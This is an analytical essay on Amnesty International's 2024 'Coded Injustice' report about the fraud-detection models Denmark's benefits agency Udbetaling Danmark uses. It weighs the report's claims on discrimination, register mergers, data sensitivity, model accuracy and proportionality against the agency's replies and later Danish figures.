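# Amnesty International's "Coded Injustice" report on Denmark's welfare fraud algorithms

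## How Denmark selects benefit cases for checks, and how Amnesty investigated

Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examines the statistical models that Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), uses to select recipients for fraud checks. Its main claim is that the models risk discriminating against migrants, refugees, racialised groups, people on low incomes and people with disabilities. Amnesty also says that linking public databases for the models amounts to mass surveillance, and argues that the models may be a form of social scoring, the rating of people by behaviour or personal traits, which the European Union's AI Act bans under certain conditions. In a statement to the employment minister on 28 November 2024, fifteen days after the report came out, Udbetaling Danmark (2024) rejected the criticism and wrote that Amnesty had knowingly based large parts of it on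 incorrect facts.

### UDK and ATP

About half of Denmark's adults receive some kind of social benefit. Municipalities handled many of the payments until 2012, when the Udbetaling Danmark Act created a single public authority, Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), to take them over. The government expected this to save 35% in administrative costs. UDK now pays benefits including state pensions, child benefits, housing benefits and maternity pay. In 2021 it paid about DKK 241 billion (EUR 32 billion) to about 2.4 million people, and in November 2024 it put the figure at DKK 260 billion a year. Municipalities still run the checks on some benefits, such as sick pay.

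UDK has a board and a director but no employees. ATP (Arbejdsmarkedets Tillægspension), which also runs a collective pension scheme with 5.7 million members, provides all of UDK's IT and everyone who works on its cases. Under the *Bekendtgørelse af lov om Udbetaling Danmark*, the September 2024 consolidated text of the Act in the state's legal database, Retsinformation, ATP assists UDK, and UDK's director must be ATP's director or someone else from ATP's top management. The employment minister appoints the board and supervises its compliance with the law, but the ministry told Amnesty that it has no power to instruct UDK on how to handle cases.

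Amnesty describes ATP inconsistently. The report calls it a "private company" in one place and a self-governing institution under an Act of 1964 in another, while Amnesty International's *Denmark*, the web page that introduces the report, uses only the first label. The second is better, because ATP's role at UDK comes from statute and, according to ATP (2025), the ATP Group pays out two of every three welfare kroner in the country on behalf of the state, the municipalities and the labour-market organisations. The label matters to the argument because Amnesty holds ATP to the United Nations' human rights standards for businesses, on top of the duties that fall on the Danish state. An ordinary private supplier, the IT company NNIT, has also developed some of the models to ATP's specifications.

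### From first payment to control case

UDK's Joint Data Unit merges public registers and runs the models on them. UDK says the unit began in 2015 with an agreement between the government and KL, the association of Danish municipalities, to make checks stronger and more uniform across the country.

Danish authorities check benefit cases in three steps. Step 1 takes place when someone applies. If a pensioner applies for the higher supplement for people who live alone, for example, a caseworker checks that she is entitled to it. Step 2 is ongoing case management, in which caseworkers carry out legally prescribed checks on selected recipients. Step 3 takes place after payments have started, and only if something about the case prompts what officials call a "wonder" (*undring*) and seems to call for a closer look.

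The models are first used at step 3, and they are only one source of cases. Others come from tip-offs, for example from a neighbour, or from referrals by the police, social services or another public body. An official on UDK's control team told Amnesty International that the team handles 5,000 to 6,000 cases a year, about 1,800 of them from the models. The official wanted more cases from the models, but Danish law requires the team to take every case that others send in. The models therefore seem to supply cases for whatever capacity remains after tip-offs and referrals.

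At this point, a model estimates from patterns in the data how likely it is that a case already in payment involves fraud or error, rather than checking the person against the rules. Udbetaling Danmark (UDK) gives the example of checking for pensioners who may have moved abroad without saying so. A machine first goes through all pensioners and rules out 98% of them. The remaining 2% are candidates for a manual check, and the unit ranks them by how much "wonder" each deserves. UDK offers this as evidence of restraint, and it is in the sense that very few people reach an investigator. But, as UDK itself points out, the machine has to process every pensioner's data to rule out the 98%.

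The output is the wonder list (*undringsliste*), the list of flagged cases that goes to investigators. If UDK runs the checks on the benefit in question, its own control team reads the list and decides which cases to open as control cases. For municipal benefits, the list goes to the municipality's control unit, which sees who is on it but not how the model works. UDK stresses that no Danish authority may stop or cut a benefit automatically. A caseworker investigates each control case by hand, hears the person's side and explains how to complain. Amnesty accepts that caseworkers review the flagged cases, but it objects to the flagging, which helps determine who is investigated.

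The Joint Data Unit also receives the results of investigations. When the government proposed the unit in 2014–15, it told Folketinget, the Danish parliament, that UDK would keep adjusting the lists for municipalities based on how earlier cases had ended. The Act now lets UDK exchange information about control cases with the municipalities to improve its search criteria. This is sensible if past investigations were even-handed, but if they were biased, using their results could carry that bias forward.

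### Register mergers

A register merger links records about the same person from separate public databases. This is easy in Denmark because its authorities keep detailed registers on everyone who lives there. Amnesty lists the following sources.

| Register or data source | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Civil registration system (CPR) | Addresses and moves, citizenship, birthplace, marital status, family and household members |
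| Buildings and dwellings (BBR) | Housing and building conditions |
| Business register (CVR) | Company ownership and business ties |
| Income data | Income |
| R75 | Tax information |
| VAT data | Value added tax |
| Regions' data | Health data, in Amnesty's description |
| STAR data | Cash benefits and sickness benefits |
| SU data | Student grants |
| Motor vehicle register | Car ownership and use |

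Another unit collects information from foreign authorities about people who claim Danish benefits: where they live abroad, when they entered and left, their marital status and children, and any property, vehicles or benefits they have there. UDK says it uses nine registers from five public authorities, plus its internal case systems.

The legal basis is almost as old as UDK. The bill that went before Folketinget in 2011–12 let UDK demand "non-sensitive" personal data from other authorities to merge registers for control purposes. The 2014–15 bill extended the mergers to benefits that municipalities run. It also covered data on third parties, and the ministry's summary for Folketinget gives a former cohabitant as the example.

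The law now gives the authorities two ways to obtain and share data, and much of the argument between Amnesty and the authorities comes from confusing them. Section 12 governs bulk mergers. It lets UDK collect and merge necessary non-sensitive data, either to check one case or to check recipients in general. Sections 9 to 11 govern what UDK and a municipality tell each other about particular people whom they suspect of having knowingly received money they were not due. Under these much looser rules, the two may exchange information on "purely private matters" about the recipient, a spouse, a cohabitant, a presumed cohabitant and other household members. Neither route requires anyone's consent. Under a separate statute, municipal control units can also obtain medical records from health professionals and financial information from employers and banks.

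Amnesty writes that UDK merges large amounts of sensitive data. The Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment (STAR), which answered for the employment ministry, replied that the law authorises UDK to cross-reference only non-sensitive data. UDK said the same and added that its data-driven checks include no information on ethnicity or religion.

The text of section 12 supports the authorities on the bulk mergers, provided "sensitive" is read in its legal sense. In EU data protection law, the term covers special categories such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. Citizenship is not one of them, and UDK confirms that it uses citizenship. STAR's statement can therefore be correct even if the models use a good deal of data that correlates with ethnicity or disability. Amnesty's claim is partly about such proxies, which are data points that look neutral but correlate with a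 protected trait, so complying with a rule about legal categories does not rebut it.

The entry for health data is harder to settle. In *Orientering om redegørelse fra Udbetaling Danmarks bestyrelse om de faktuelle forhold*, the employment minister, Halsboe-Jørgensen (2024), told a parliamentary committee that the only location data UDK uses are a person's registered address and the municipality or region where they use their health card. If that is all the regions supply, the unit learns where someone sees a doctor but not why. This would reconcile the two accounts, though the minister was relaying UDK's own description, not the findings of an inspection.

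### What Amnesty did

Others had examined the system before Amnesty. The Danish think tank Justitia published an analysis of UDK's "systematic monitoring" in 2019, AlgorithmWatch published an article in 2020 that called the system a surveillance behemoth, and researchers at the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote about the profiling models in 2021. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, published an investigation with the magazine *Wired* and later shared documents on the models with Amnesty.

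Amnesty's research ran from May 2022 to April 2024. The researchers spent most of the first year reading and holding nine preliminary meetings with academics, journalists and civil society groups. Between September 2023 and January 2024 they held 34 interviews. Nine were with a total of 12 officials, including UDK's data scientists, municipal fraud investigators, and staff of the appeals board and the data protection authority. Six were with women who had come to Denmark as refugees from Syria, Iraq or Lebanon and received benefits through UDK. Twelve people with disabilities, 11 of them over 50, took part in two focus groups. Amnesty also designed a survey with LOKK, the national organisation of women's shelters, on whether women in shelters could use UDK's digital system and whether they had been accused of maternity benefit fraud. Caseworkers in 25 shelters answered on the women's behalf.

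These are small groups, and Amnesty found its participants through organisations that campaign for them. This is a reasonable way to learn how people experience the checks, but it can't show how often the models flag refugees or people with disabilities. Amnesty also had trouble finding anyone who would talk about a UDK fraud investigation, because people feared a backlash from the authorities.

Amnesty had to get such figures from UDK. It sent freedom-of-information requests to the agency, the employment ministry, the data protection authority and the control units of four municipalities. It asked UDK for the models' code and data and, in January 2024, proposed a joint audit with UDK's data scientists. UDK refused all of this, saying that the data were too sensitive and that details of the models would show fraudsters how to avoid detection. Amnesty then asked for the models' outcomes broken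 down by demographic group, which it needed to test for discrimination. UDK refused again, saying that it did not hold the demographic data and had no history of high-risk cases because it constantly overwrote those records.

Amnesty's and UDK's accounts agree on the facts. *How We Did It*, which Amnesty's Algorithmic Accountability Lab wrote for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), presents these refusals as a lack of transparency. UDK says it held two meetings with Amnesty, answered two access requests and gave "considerable insight" into its checks, though only limited insight into the central algorithms.

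The argument that disclosure would help fraudsters has some force against publication, since anyone who knows a model's inputs knows what to hide. It has less force against a confidential audit. UDK had already given a parliamentary committee fuller information in confidence in August 2023, so it could disclose more without making the details public. The second refusal may be more revealing, because if UDK keeps no outcomes by group, it cannot have used its own records to test its models for discrimination either. Amnesty concedes that deleting records protects privacy, but it wanted UDK to retain aggregate figures for such tests. Public statistics would not have filled the gap because, according to a bill before Folketinget in October 2024, ministers had not used their power to make rules on publishing the results of checks by UDK and the municipalities.

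A later case gives some reason to doubt how carefully UDK applies its exemptions. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger* (2025) is an opinion by Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman on a journalist's request for UDK's data protection impact assessment of several checks. UDK had withheld some facts because it now considered them wrong, and had inserted the word "can" into headings it thought inaccurate. The ombudsman held that an authority cannot generally withhold facts for this reason if its risk assessment was partly based on them. The ombudsman also criticised other parts of UDK's handling of the request and recommended that UDK reopen the case. During the inquiry, UDK released several passages it had first withheld to protect its checks, including much of an annex on the tools it uses.

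According to the same opinion, UDK told the data protection authority in 2023 about six control solutions that use AI. That figure is more recent and more relevant than the often repeated "about 60" fraud models, which Amnesty's executive summary gives for 2019. The body of the report says "up to 60" algorithms, for fraud detection "and other purposes", so the older figure is an upper limit and covers more than fraud control. The two counts do not necessarily contradict each other, because a "solution" may contain more than one model.

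Amnesty obtained documents on four models, which deal with relationship status, ties to other countries, sham employment before maternity leave and unusual patterns of sick leave. UDK had blacked out many of the inputs and all the weights that determine how much each input counts.

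## What the model documents show about discrimination

Amnesty bases its discrimination argument mostly on how UDK designed the models, and it takes its definitions from the EU's Race Equality Directive. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably than a comparable person because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination is applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. A model can discriminate indirectly without data on ethnicity if some of its inputs are proxies for it. Amnesty gives the example of postcodes, which correlate with residents' ethnicity and income in a segregated city.

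The documents cover four models:

| Model | What UDK uses it to find | Method | Known inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Really Single" | People who receive child allowance or a pension supplement as single but may have a partner | Isolation forest | Income, marital status, past cohabitation, length of stay in the area and country, time since the father of a new child was single, home size and number of rooms, "regional contact" |
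| "Model Abroad" | People who have left Denmark without saying so | Naive Bayes and random forest | Citizenship, entry and exit, income, property, bank account, "unknown spouse", "advance information" |
| "Fictitious Employment" | Maternity benefit claims based on a sham job | Naive Bayes | Pay, pay rises before the qualifying period, contract length, number and timing of salary registrations, failure to return to the job, departure from Denmark, family ties to the company, the company's eligibility for reimbursement |
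| "Unusual Sickness Absence" | Suspicious patterns of sick leave | DBSCAN clustering | Blacked out |

None of the documents gives outcomes by ethnicity, income or disability, so they can show how a model might disadvantage a group but not whether it has.

### "Really Single"

An isolation forest works because unusual cases are easy to separate from the rest. The program picks an input at random, such as the size of the home, and a random cut-off between that input's smallest and largest values. It splits the cases at the cut-off, then splits each group again in the same way until every case is alone. It repeats this process many times and treats the cases that needed few splits on average as outliers.

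In an invented example, eight pensioners all claim as single. Seven live in flats of 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 square metres, and the eighth, a widow, has stayed in the family house of 200 square metres. A random cut between 50 and 200 isolates her whenever it falls above 80, which happens 80% of the time. No single cut can isolate the pensioner with 65 square metres. The widow is the clear outlier, although nothing suggests that she has a partner. With more inputs, one odd value may matter less, but the model still measures how rare someone's circumstances are and has no direct measure of whether they are lying.

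Amnesty calls the method unsupervised in its table of models and in the chapter on low incomes, but supervised in the chapter on households. Unsupervised is almost certainly right, since an isolation forest needs no labelled examples of fraud. The difference matters because a supervised model can reproduce the prejudices of past investigators. An isolation forest has a different weakness, because it treats whatever is most common in the data as normal.

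UDK blacked out the weights, but one chart gives an indirect view of them through SHAP values, which measure how much each input raised or lowered a person's score relative to the average. Inputs on housing and residence, including a "housing score" and a score for atypical residents, appear to have a large influence. Officials told Amnesty that these inputs draw on the civil registration and buildings registers, and that the buildings register has more errors because owners do not always update it. Some outliers may therefore result from uncorrected errors in the recorded number of rooms.

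Amnesty cites a 2022 study by Anika Liversage and Mikkel Rytter of elderly people from ethnic minorities to show how household data could act as a proxy for ethnicity. Only 3% of elderly majority Danes lived in extended families with children and grandchildren, compared with 14% of Arab elderly people, 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. If a model flagged everyone in such households among 100,000 elderly majority Danes and 1,000 elderly people from Pakistan, it would flag 3,000 of the Danes and 410 of the Pakistanis. Most of those flagged would be majority Danes, but a Pakistani pensioner would be almost 14 times as likely to be flagged, and indirect discrimination is about this difference in risk.

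The real model may not do this. The study covers elderly people in general, not just those who claim a supplement as single people, and UDK has not disclosed how household size affects its scores. Amnesty's article for GIJN also lists people with more than two children among those at risk, but the number of children is not among the known inputs.

UDK's guideline for caseworkers defines cohabitants as people who share a household, could legally marry each other, and get the financial and practical advantages that couples have. A pensioner cannot legally marry their child or grandchild, so living with one as an adult should not affect the supplement. If the model flagged such a household for its size alone, it would trigger an investigation over something irrelevant to the benefit.

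The guideline also says that there are "no fixed boundaries" between being single and cohabiting, and that two people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship. Amnesty argues that this broad definition makes people in unusual households more likely to be flagged. But the guideline applies after the flag, when a caseworker decides the case. Its vagueness is a problem mainly because it makes it hard for people to prove they are single. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable as long as single people get higher benefits under Danish law.

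The income input is the clearest sign that UDK looks for poverty itself. According to the documents, one purpose of the input is to find people whose monthly income is so small that they are unlikely to manage on it. Presumably, UDK reasons that a hidden partner may be paying their bills. But some of these people may actually be living on very little, and the model would then treat their poverty as a sign of fraud. Amnesty found that income had a "not-insignificant" effect on the scores but conceded that the evidence is inconclusive. An isolation forest given raw incomes would pick out unusually high ones as readily as unusually low ones, so the effect on poor recipients depends on how UDK constructed the input.

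### "Model Abroad"

"Model Abroad" scores the strength of a recipient's ties to other countries relative to those of other recipients, so "medium" or "high" ties are strong only by comparison. UDK is mainly interested in countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. According to Amnesty, Denmark has agreements with EEA countries that make it easier to check whether someone has moved there.

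UDK tested the score on past cases to see whether ties outside the EEA correlated with known fraud or control cases. UDK and its control unit then agreed to focus on people with medium or strong ties and select those with the most unusual living conditions. According to the documents, foreign affiliation is not itself an indicator of fraud in this process. Amnesty still calls it a de facto indicator, which seems fair because it determines whose living conditions UDK examines.

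*How Denmark's Welfare State Became a Surveillance Nightmare* (2023), an earlier investigation by Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* that the Pulitzer Center republished, describes what appears to be the same model. The model's inputs included whether the recipient or a relative had ever emigrated from Denmark, and whether the recipient had ever been a citizen of another country. The second input is more troubling than current citizenship would be, because it separates naturalised Danes from people who have only ever been Danish.

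Amnesty argues that using citizenship and other foreign ties directly discriminates on the basis of nationality, race, ethnicity and migration status, whatever weight the inputs have. UDK replied that the control considers attachment to Denmark and attachment abroad, and gives more weight to the first. UDK said it follows up a case only if the person has weak or no attachment to Denmark and medium or high attachment to another country. It also said that citizenship has a low weight and can never produce more than a weak attachment by itself. In 2023 the head of the data unit, Annika Jacobsen, gave the Pulitzer Center's reporters a similar account, adding that the person must also live at a "suspicious address".

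Even a low weight for citizenship can decide a borderline case, although the model is unlikely to flag a foreign citizen with a settled life in Denmark if it works as UDK describes. Suppose that a bank account in Thailand adds two points, Thai citizenship adds one, and three points make a medium attachment. Two pensioners have equally weak ties to Denmark, and both have an account in Thailand. The Danish citizen scores two and drops out, while the Thai citizen scores three and stays in. Citizenship would have decided the outcome, even though UDK's statement that citizenship alone gives only a weak attachment would be true. If citizenship never affects the outcome, UDK could remove it without changing the model's results.

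UDK justifies this by saying that the groups behave differently. An official told Amnesty that foreign citizens have more reason to leave when they retire, often because they have family in their home country. Amnesty replies that foreign ties "do not evidently correlate to fraud". That is hard to reconcile with the documents, which show that UDK tested for such a correlation and was satisfied with the result. But past investigators had chosen the cases, which weakens the test. Amnesty also proposes tax residency as a simpler and less intrusive check. This may not help much with people who leave without telling the authorities, since tax records may still list them as living in Denmark.

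Amnesty's legal case is stronger for nationality than for ethnicity. But Article 3(2) of the Race Equality Directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, so the definitions Amnesty quotes are not enough to decide the question. Amnesty also relies on UN human rights law, which is a stronger basis because it covers "national or social origin" and "other status".

The nearest EU precedent on ethnicity goes against Amnesty. *Notits om begrebet ”herkomst” i profilafklaringsværktøjet ift. databeskyttelsesforordningen* (2019), by the Danish government's legal adviser, Kammeradvokaten, summarises the case. A Danish lender, Jyske Finans, asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity, but not his Danish-born partner. The EU Court of Justice held that this was not discrimination based on ethnic origin, because a country of birth does not by itself establish ethnicity.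 Citizenship presumably does not either. But the case concerned a single criterion, and a model that combines citizenship, family emigration and property abroad could come closer to identifying an ethnic group.

A 2022 Danish ruling also gives the authorities some support, but it concerned a tool with a different purpose. *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026), by Denmark's Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd), reports that the Board of Equal Treatment found no unlawful discrimination in a tool that used "non-Western origin" as one input to estimate newly unemployed people's risk of long-term unemployment. That tool was meant to help job centres support people early, whereas a flag from "Model Abroad" can lead to a fraud investigation. The council uses the case to argue that a lawful tool is not necessarily ethical.

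### Whether citizenship is sensitive data

UDK calls citizenship non-sensitive data that objectively links a person to a country. Amnesty answers that citizenship can reveal ethnicity and therefore falls under the definition of sensitive data in Article 4 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Article 4 defines terms such as personal data, profiling and health data, but not sensitive data. The relevant rule is Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, which restricts the use of data "revealing racial or ethnic origin". Amnesty cites Article 9 correctly elsewhere in its report, so the reference to Article 4 looks like a slip.

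Citizenship is not a listed category, so the argument is about whether it counts as "revealing" one. In a note on country of birth in the unemployment tool, Kammeradvokaten wrote that the Danish data protection authority does not normally treat nationality as sensitive, even though it can be a more or less strong indication of ethnicity or religion. Kammeradvokaten also warned that the courts had not yet settled the question.

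A later EU ruling supports a broader reading. In a Lithuanian case about publishing the name of an official's partner, the Court held that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal a trait such as sexual orientation, according to a note by NJORD Law Firm. PANELFIT's *Special categories of personal data*, guidance from a European research project, sets the threshold for such an inference at a "reasonable degree of certainty", judged case by case. In its example, a person's name, birthplace, languages and primary school together are enough to reveal ethnic origin.

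On this reading, UDK is probably right about citizenship on its own, but its position is weaker for a merged record that also contains a person's birthplace and family relationships.

### "Fictitious Employment" and "Unusual Sickness Absence"

"Fictitious Employment" is a Naive Bayes model. It compares how common each trait is among known fraud cases and among legitimate ones, and multiplies the results:

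odds of fraud after = odds before × (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × …

Here p is the share of fraud cases with a given trait and q is the share of legitimate cases with it. The method is called "naive" because it assumes the traits are independent within each group. That assumption is doubtful for pay, pay rises and salary registrations, so the model may count much the same evidence more than once.

The larger problem is that p, the share of fraud cases with a given trait, is estimated from very few cases. According to one passage in Amnesty's report, UDK trained the model on 25 cases, all from 2016; according to others, it used "roughly 30." If 5 of 25 fraud cases involved a short contract, the estimate for p would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 41%. If 10% of legitimate recipients also had short contracts, the model would double its estimate of the odds of fraud for anyone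 who had one. The true multiplier could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.1, so a short contract might be strong evidence of fraud or weak evidence of innocence.

The inputs are mostly sensible. An investigator looking for sham jobs would want to know about a sudden pay rise before the qualifying period, or a relative who owns the company. This supports using a short list of rules that people can read and challenge, but not weights estimated from 25 cases. The documents contain nothing on how well the model performs.

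Amnesty also fears a feedback loop that harms low earners. In a hypothetical example, a low-paid group and a better-paid group are the same size, and 2% of each commit fraud. Investigators check 800 people in the low-paid group and 200 in the other, and find 16 and 4 cases. Low earners now make up 80% of known fraud cases, although both groups commit fraud at the same rate. A model trained on these cases gives low earners higher scores, so investigators check more of them, and low earners make up an even larger share of the fraud cases in the next round of training data.

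The documents do not show that this has happened, though it could. Amnesty concedes that it cannot tell whether low earners were over-represented in the 2016 cases. The loop also requires UDK to retrain the model on its own results, but the training data came from a single year, which suggests that UDK had not done this when it wrote the documents. It is also unclear whether low pay raises the score. Maternity benefit depends on earnings, so someone inventing a job has a reason to report a high wage.

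The "Unusual Sickness Absence" model uses DBSCAN, which groups cases that have enough close neighbours and leaves the rest as noise, which UDK can then treat as unusual. People with chronic illnesses might well have unusual patterns of absence, but whether the model disadvantages them is unknown, because UDK blacked out so much of the input list that Amnesty could not report any of it.

### Which kind of bias to test for

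UDK rejected Amnesty's finding that discriminatory structures are built into the models, but gave no further explanation. Figures on outcomes by group would help to settle the dispute, though they would not give a single answer. According to Dataetisk Råd, bias can arise in four ways: the model can use data about groups, and groups can differ in the assessments they receive, in how precise the model is for them and in the types of error it makes about them. The council warns that reducing one kind of bias can increase another, and that removing all four at once is sometimes impossible.

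An invented example with "Model Abroad" shows why. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 foreign citizens and 20 of 1,000 Danes have moved abroad without telling UDK. The model finds half of the real cases in each group, and half of its flags in each group are correct. It flags 40 foreign citizens, 20 of them wrongly, and 20 Danes, 10 of them wrongly. The model treats the groups equally by these two measures, but an innocent foreign citizen has a 2.1% chance of being flagged and an innocent Dane has a 1.0% chance. UDK could close the gap by requiring stronger evidence before flagging foreign citizens, but it would then miss more of the real cases among them. It could instead accept weaker evidence for flagging Danes, but a larger share of those flags would then be wrong.

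Removing citizenship from the model would end the explicit use of that trait, which is the basis of Amnesty's direct discrimination charge. But property, travel and family data would still correlate with citizenship, so society would still have to decide which kinds of bias it is willing to live with. Johan Busse, who chairs Dataetisk Råd, argues that this is the important question.

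## What the case figures and interviews show about accuracy and surveillance

UDK has no results by ethnicity, income or disability, but it did send Amnesty overall results for three controls in 2023. They are the best available evidence of how accurate the models are. In April 2024 UDK had told Amnesty International that it had used evaluation metrics to develop a model but had not documented them, and that it was not creating new ones. It supplied these figures when Amnesty asked again before publication:

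| Control | Model | Cases requested | Control cases opened | Cases with revenue | Yield (share of requested cases) | Opened cases without revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single status | "Really Single" | 412 | 292 | 135 | 33% | 54% |
| Unreported departures | "Model Abroad" | 511 | 351 | 36 | 7% | 90% |
| Parental leave | "Fictitious Employment", plus a check on income during leave | 491 | 207 | 72 | 15% | 65% |

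A requested case is one that UDK chose to receive from the data-driven control, and a case with revenue is one that ended with a benefit stopped or reduced. The last two columns follow Amnesty's calculations. They don't add up to 100% because the first is a share of requested cases and the second is a share of opened cases. For example, the 135 successful single-status cases are 33% of those requested but 46% of those opened.

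UDK judges its controls by a different measure, the share of requested cases that the control team thinks worth opening. "Model Abroad" scores 69% on this measure and "Really Single" 71%, although a case from "Really Single" was more than four times as likely to end with revenue. Amnesty is right to object to the measure, because it records how often investigators found a case suspicious, not how often their suspicion was correct.

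The failure rates are uncertain because, as UDK warned Amnesty, a case opened in one year may close in another. Some of the 2023 successes may therefore belong to cases opened in 2022, and some cases opened in late 2023 may still have been open. Amnesty nevertheless writes that 54% of the opened single-status cases were legitimate. The distortion should be small if UDK opens about the same number of cases every year, but the figures would overstate the failure rate of a control that had just expanded. The parental-leave row also combines two controls, so the yield of "Fictitious Employment" alone is unknown.

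Revenue doesn't prove fraud either, because UDK counts honest mistakes too. Eiriksson (2019) wrote in *Udbetaling Danmarks systematiske overvågning*, an analysis by the think tank Justitia, that UDK's data matching led to 705 cases of stopped, changed or repaid benefits in 2017. UDK reported only about 25 cases to the police that year, though some of the others may have been frauds too small or too hard to prove.

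Amnesty in one place calls the wrongly investigated cases "false negatives", but it means false positives. A false negative is a case of fraud or error that the model misses, and counting them would require checking people the model did not flag. Amnesty also says UDK must ensure that false positives do not occur. No method of selecting cases can meet that standard, and Amnesty itself explains that reducing one type of error risks increasing the other.

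### Comparing the models with other ways of choosing cases

A model's yield means little without knowing how many cases investigators would have found by another method. Suppose they can check 500 pensioners a year and 7% of the model's suggestions are right, which gives 35 real cases. If 1 in 1,000 pensioners has moved abroad without reporting it, 500 random checks a year would find one case every two years, so the model finds 70 times as many. If 1 in 20 has moved, random checks would find 25 cases a year, and the model finds only 10 more.

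UDK gave Amnesty no results from random checks, and the published estimates are too rough to replace them. Eiriksson wrote that no reliable figures exist for wrong payments in Denmark. She cited a 2011 estimate by the research centre SFI that fraud, recipients' mistakes and authorities' mistakes account for 2–4% of spending on social benefits, or DKK 5–10 billion a year. SFI described this estimate as very uncertain, and it measures the share of spending rather than the share of recipients. Unreported moves abroad can account for only part of that total, so "Model Abroad" is probably more accurate than random selection, but how much more is unknown.

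UDK's other control cases offer a better comparison. According to Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Tilsynsskema vedrørende 2023 til Udbetaling Danmarks bestyrelse* (2024), the employment ministry's annual review of UDK, the control team opened 7,039 cases in 2023 and settled 1,736 with revenue, or about 25%. The equivalent rate was higher for the controls on single status (46%) and parental leave (35%), and much lower for the control on unreported departures (10%). The comparison is imperfect because the average includes cases from models, which make up roughly 30% of the total according to the control team.

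Udbetaling Danmark (UDK) defends "Model Abroad" by pointing to the amount of money found in its successful cases. The 36 successful cases in 2023 were worth DKK 9.2 million, and the same control had found another DKK 12.5 million by mid-November 2024. The 2023 figure is about DKK 256,000 per successful case, compared with an average of DKK 66,000 across all of UDK's control cases with revenue. Counting unsuccessful cases too, the control brought in about DKK 26,000 per case, compared with an average of DKK 16,000, if UDK calculated both totals in the same way.

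On these figures, "Model Abroad" is a good use of investigators' time, but UDK opens almost nine cases that bring in no revenue for every one that succeeds. The amounts are also partly hypothetical because, according to the municipality of Copenhagen, UDK and the municipalities count what a recipient would have received over the next 12 months if the benefit had continued.

More recent figures exist for municipal benefits. KL's *Effektmåling af kommunernes kontrolindsats 2023* and the editions for 2024 and 2025 give the share of cases from each source that led to a repayment claim or a future saving:

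| Source of the case | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Data Unit | 16% | 17% | 25% |
| Anonymous tip-offs | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| Municipality's own cases | 35% | 37% | 40% |

These figures cover register matching in general, so they don't measure the models in Amnesty's report. But they suggest that matching the records of large numbers of people produces leads about as reliable as anonymous tip-offs, and less reliable than the suspicions of local staff. The leads also bring in less money. In 2025 the average case from the Joint Data Unit brought in about DKK 12,000, compared with DKK 22,000 for an anonymous tip-off and DKK 41,000 for a case started by the municipality.

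The unit's success rate has improved mainly because municipalities handled fewer of its cases. The number they handled fell from 9,078 in 2023 to 6,443 in 2025, while the number of successful cases rose only from about 1,450 to 1,590. The drop spared several thousand people an investigation that would have found nothing.

### Copenhagen's experience

Copenhagen's control unit gave Amnesty the sources of its residence cases, in which it checks whether people live where they are registered:

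| Source | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Register searches | 22 | 80 |
| Enquiries from citizens | 9 | 11 |
| Public authorities | 327 | 329 |

The table counts referrals, not proven fraud, and doesn't show which source was most reliable. Amnesty nevertheless treats the small number of register cases as evidence that register mergers identify little fraud. Amnesty also writes that register mergers produced few cases compared with sources such as tip-offs, but citizens supplied fewer cases than the registers in both years. Only public authorities supplied more.

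An official at the unit told Amnesty that when UDK sends cases, "more often than not there is no fraud", and that the models seem to be the work of people without casework experience. This does not necessarily contradict the UDK control team's wish for more cases from the models, because Copenhagen was judging the leads it received for municipal checks, while UDK's team was judging leads for UDK's benefits.

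Copenhagen's later results fit the official's view. In 2024, 21 of the 355 cases the unit closed came from register matching, and they accounted for 0.6% of its savings. In 2025 only one of 307 did, because the unit gave priority to referrals and had no staff left to draw cases from the Joint Data Unit. The number of register cases therefore depends partly on the municipality's workload, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of accuracy. Copenhagen has continued to pursue scoring, however. It introduced a digital tool called Fraud and Failure at the end of 2024, and in 2025 it ranked some cases by the tool's scores to test whether the scores were valid.

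### Whether the checks are necessary and proportionate

Human rights law allows a state to interfere with people's privacy if the interference has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, is necessary (no less intrusive measure would do), and is proportionate (the harm does not outweigh the benefit). Amnesty argues that UDK fails the last two tests. UDK processes data on millions of people but can inspect only a few thousand cases a year, and many of those inspections find nothing. Amnesty reasons that an ineffective tool cannot be necessary.

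Eiriksson had made a similar argument in 2019. UDK's mergers covered up to 2.7 million recipients, some counted more than once, and led to 1,094 cases in 2018, or one for about every 2,500 records. She concluded that there were strong grounds to think the system violated the right to privacy, although too little information was available for a full assessment.

UDK told Amnesty that its use of data was "legally grounded". That answers whether the use was legal, but a law can authorise a disproportionate measure. UDK addressed proportionality in its later statement to the minister, where it pointed to the automatic filter that rules out most recipients. It also argued that sharing data between authorities is a basic condition of the Danish public sector, but this describes Danish practice without justifying it.

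Amnesty's argument is weak where it infers that the algorithms are ineffective because they are often wrong. The "Really Single" algorithm led to revenue in almost half of the cases that investigators opened, so it is hardly useless. Amnesty's case would be stronger if it named a less intrusive method that would find as much. Tip-offs are an obvious candidate, but Amnesty also criticises surveillance by neighbours. It is fair to expect UDK to show that no better method exists, and UDK has not done so.

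Eiriksson proposes instead that UDK use data mainly to check entitlement when people apply or their circumstances change, and that it phase out the retrospective checks or limit them to far fewer people. UDK would then have a specific reason to look at most of the people whose data it used. But this approach would work worst against people who conceal a partner or a move abroad, the people "Really Single" and "Model Abroad" are supposed to find.

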